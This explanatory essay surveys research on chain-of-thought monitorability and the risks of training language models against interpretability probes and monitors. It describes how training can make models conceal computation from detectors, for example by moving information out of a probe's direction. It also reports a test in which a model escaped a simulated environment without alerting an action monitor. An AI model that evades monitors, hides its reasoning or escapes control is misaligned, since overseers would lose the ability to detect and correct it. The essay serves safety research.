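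The researchers tested two countermeasures, which improved monitorability in two of three settings with similar or better task performance. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, describes a slower way to lose monitorability that these countermeasures would not prevent. Developers may use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, fix them and train again. Over many rounds, the training setups they keep may partly be those in which the model's reasoning didn't reveal a problem.

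The same paper notes that supervising the reasoning directly could make it safer and improve oversight of tasks whose results are hard to judge. It calls for research into the trade-off. If rewarding outputs also affects the reasoning, developers can't avoid that trade-off entirely by keeping the monitor out of the reward.

### Steps that models no longer write down

Written reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring when nobody penalises it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can shape its reasoning when told to, which they call controllability. Models solved problems better without written reasoning when their base model predicted text better, and some changes of architecture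 had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with text prediction, and asks all leading developers to publish how it looks in their own models. If the link is causal, ordinary progress in training will keep moving computation out of the text.

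The evidence on controllability has become less reassuring over 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more post-training made them worse at it. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning can make them better at it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from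 about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Watching actions doesn't fully make up for this. In one test, researchers told models to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor read only their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of trials. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says oversight is increasingly critical because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

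*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so that developers can see which one failed first. A better monitor would help if the loan model wrote about the postcode and the monitor missed it, but if the model never wrote about the postcode, overseers need to read the activations instead. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before the models that review transcripts. Whether developers may also train on such probes is therefore becoming a practical question.

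### The case against training on a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, warned in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

A small formula shows why. Let b be the amount of unwanted computation and k the detector's sensitivity to it, so that the detector's score is s = k × b. For small changes,

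change in s ≈ k × (change in b) + b × (change in k)

If b and k both start at 1, training can bring the score down to 0.2 by reducing either b or k to 0.2. The penalty is the same in both cases, but only reducing b helps the applicants. A detector that was not used in training can distinguish the two cases if its own sensitivity is still 1. Its score falls to 0.2 if training removed most of the computation, and stays at 1 if training only made the computation harder for the detector used in training to register.

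Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, turned the warning into a rule in March 2025: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Here X is the model's final output, M is the method that produced it, and T is the technique for inspecting that method. Developers rely on inspection to find out that a model misbehaves, and training on T would make inspection fail where they need it most. Under this rule, the bank could use a probe to discover that the loan model estimates ethnicity, but it would have to respond without training on the probe's output, such as by correcting the biased records.

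Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, and others want developers to keep a held-out measure that they use to check a model but never to train it. A commenter on a later post by the researcher Neel Nanda gave a strong argument for using internals as that measure. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it, and then the activations behind that reasoning. If they train on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check, so they can't easily tell whether training removed the problem from the activations or only made it unreadable there.

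Choosing a model by its score on a held-out measure has an effect similar to training on that measure, even if the measure is kept out of the loss. Suppose the bank trains 20 loan models, all of them biased, and releases one that passes a held-out probe. If the probe has an independent 5% chance of missing the bias in each model, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A held-out measure therefore keeps its value only if developers use it rarely and look for the cause of a failure instead of trying again until a model passes.

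### The case for research

Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues against a special prohibition on training with internals. Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs but reject it for written reasoning, and Nanda sees no basic reason to rule it out for internals. Whether it should be ruled out depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

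Using a model's internals in training might also let developers specify things that they can't specify through its outputs. An honest answer looks the same whether a model gives it for good reasons or because it has recognised a test. If the activations differ between the two cases, a training signal based on them could favour the good reasons.

Nanda distinguishes several methods that critics often treat as one. Developers can send gradients through a probe, use the probe's score as a reward, or add and remove directions in the activations during training. With each method, they can also retrain their tools during training. Nanda expects these methods to work best for shaping how a model generalises, and to do less damage when used for goals such as tidier code than when used for honesty.

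Critics replied to the charge of a double standard by pointing to the need for a held-out detector. Training on outputs leaves other evidence untouched, they argued, while training on internals may not. Nanda answered that there are many tools for reading internals. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and a tool that fails for one concept may work for others. Nanda also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to serve as a final test, saying that it had not been shown to do anything important except detect misuse. OpenAI has since used probes to monitor its own agents, which weakens that point but doesn't establish how much the probes contribute.

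Critics also worry about who bears the burden of proof. One commenter expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had shown that it causes concealment, and noted that Anthropic had originally trained on written reasoning. Nanda thought outsiders could easily test for concealment, and that leading companies were unlikely to use internals soon because doing so would complicate their training systems. Other commenters disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. If they are right, the research could affect commercial models before anyone knows whether it is safe. That would make testing for concealment more urgent and publishing a method without such a test riskier.

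### Goodfire's programme

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* goes further and proposes using interpretability to steer training. The company was founded to develop and apply interpretability tools, so it stands to gain if developers accept the idea. The essay describes the company's own results and mentions successful algorithms without giving details.

The programme starts by breaking a training update into parts that people can name. For each entry i of a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire calculates

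average over tokens of aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is the entry's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient in the residual stream. In Goodfire's example, a model trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate, and the calculation shows it learning both the mathematics and the style. The aim is to let developers keep the mathematics and reject the style. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles could make such choices for every training example.

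Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, as it did for the evil vector in Grant and colleagues' experiment. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that avoid "fighting backprop", or opposing what the data require. Its main evidence is the hallucination study by Prasad and colleagues, in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model supplied the rewards and still worked on the trained model. This is a counterexample to the claim that training on a probe always ruins the probe, but it covers only one model and one kind of error.

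Goodfire acknowledges that training a model with interpretability tools conflicts with using them to test it, and suggests keeping separate tools for each job. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final test can use slower, more thorough ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

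Commenters on Nanda's post disagreed about how Goodfire would make money. One couldn't see how the company could justify a valuation of more than $1.2 billion without helping to train leading models. Nanda, whom Goodfire's essay thanks for comments, didn't believe this was the company's main plan and pointed to its scientific clients.

### Byrnes's conditional defence

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts that Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's warnings apply to today's language models, but defends a different design. Steven Byrnes studies how brain-like AI might work, and in his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires occupy separate systems that learn in different ways. People feel rewarded when they believe a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward. The reward then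 changes what the person wants, but doesn't directly change the belief.

In an AI system built this way, a detector would read the beliefs, h, and affect only the weights w that score each plan as w · h. Training could make a deceptive plan less attractive, but no gradient would rearrange h so that the detector missed the plan. This removes the direct pressure on k in the formula above. Language models lack this separation because the same weights encode both their knowledge and their behavioral tendencies.

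Byrnes later added the qualification that rewards can make a deceptive plan more common if the plan already exists and the detector misses it. Suppose the system follows an honest plan 99% of the time and such a deceptive plan 1% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 2 respectively. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies a plan's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After five rounds, the system chooses the deceptive plan about 60% of the time. If that plan's probability had started at zero, it would have stayed there. Separation therefore stops training from directly creating concealment, but training can still select concealment that arises by chance.

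People learn to avoid thoughts and situations that would trigger their sympathy, which is a similar reason for caution. Byrnes considers the design worth studying but not a guaranteed solution. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to confine rewards to the parameters that hold a model's desires, but noted that nobody knows whether such parameters exist or how to create them without harming performance.

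### Whether a held-out measure stays independent

Most of these positions depend on how training on one detector affects another. Goodfire's division of tools could work if the second detector remains reliable after developers train against the first. Otherwise, the critics are right that developers lose their ability to check the model.

The evidence is mixed. When researchers trained models against regularly updated probes, newly trained linear probes could still detect the property afterwards. But in Wong and colleagues' experiments, a probe's score for the same responses fell during training even though no gradient passed through the probe. One commenter on Nanda's post expected rewards to be more dangerous than gradients, because a gradient can exploit the weaknesses of one probe, while a reward may favour changes that affect many probes at once.

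Goodfire points out that its most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how different the training and testing tools can be. It hopes that more flexible tools, such as activation oracles, will escape this limit. But an earlier experiment showed that an oracle can fail to report a concept because of its own training, so the absence of a report would be weak evidence that a trained probe was right.

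Even people who favour the research disagree about retraining a probe during training. Nanda worries that it teaches a model to be unreadable to linear probes in general, whereas after training against a fixed probe, developers can probably fit a new one. A commenter objected that if new probes have been able to read the model's representations each time they moved, this will probably continue. Nanda replied that the pressure accumulates. If each of 50 rounds carried an independent 3% risk of making the property unreadable, the overall risk would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The property stayed readable in the experiment with updated probes, but that experiment used existing text and a limited amount of training.

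The commenter who objected to Nanda's view had also proposed calculating the gradient through the fitting of the probe. Refitting would adjust the probe to any rotation of the activations, so training couldn't lower the penalty just by moving the information to another direction, which is the easiest way to hide it. But the model could still lower the penalty by storing the information in a form that no linear probe can read.

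### Whether honesty is easier to learn than concealment

Nanda's best argument is that a training signal only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn, because gradient descent usually takes the easiest route to a lower loss. A moderately good probe could be enough to move a model from one solution to another that fits the data almost as well.

This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier tasks reduced reward hacking. If the bank trains its loan model to reproduce the old biased decisions, no honest solution fits the data, so any penalty on the ethnicity estimate works against the task loss. The bank should correct the records before considering a penalty.

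Critics can reply that developers often don't know which solution is easier, and that the easier one may change. *BLOCK-EM* found that misalignment returned through other directions when training continued long enough. A held-out measure is therefore useful even to someone who accepts Nanda's argument, because it can show when concealment has become easier.

### Whether small experiments predict large models

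Most experiments with probes in training used models with between 4 and 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The result of Baker and colleagues seems to hold across sizes, since Qwen3-4B behaved similarly. OpenAI's accidental training on reasoning is a rare test at commercial scale, and the damage was too small to see. The two results are compatible if the amount of training pressure matters more than model size, but nobody has varied both systematically.

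AISI's findings give a more specific reason to doubt that results on small models carry over to more capable ones. A small model that has to write out its reasoning has fewer ways to conceal a computation than a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down. A method that leaves the small model readable might not leave the more capable one readable. Developers may also not notice the change. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. Results on small models can show that a method causes concealment, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

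### Penalties that target no particular thought

Yudkowsky's warning is about a penalty that falls when a detector stops registering a bad thought. It doesn't directly apply to penalties for sparsity and modularity, which don't depend on a detector. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights, for example, depends only on how many there are, so hiding an ethnicity estimate lowers it no more than rearranging any other computation of the same size.

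Penalties that don't target the signals overseers rely on can still hide features as a side effect, as happened with SoLU when LayerNorm restored features that had looked negligible. Developers can also introduce a target through how they choose among models. If a bank tries many strengths of a sparsity penalty and keeps the model in which its auditor finds no trace of ethnicity, it has selected for a model that passes the auditor's tests, even though the model may still use ethnicity.

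*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) provides the closest evidence that general pressure can help. Bakker and Anwar reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, without using a monitor or labels for bad behaviour. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If the loan model approves half of all applications, the mutual information is 1 bit when the reasoning always reveals the decision and 0 bits when the reasoning is the same stock phrases every time.

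The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, including one trained against a monitor. In undamaged models, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. Pressure on reasoning can therefore make oversight easier when it favours informative reasoning instead of penalising what the reasoning says. But mutual information doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true. If the loan model wrote "short credit history" whenever it refused someone because of their postcode, and only then, the phrase would predict those refusals perfectly and still give the wrong reason. To find that out, the auditor would have to change the postcode and see whether the decision changed.
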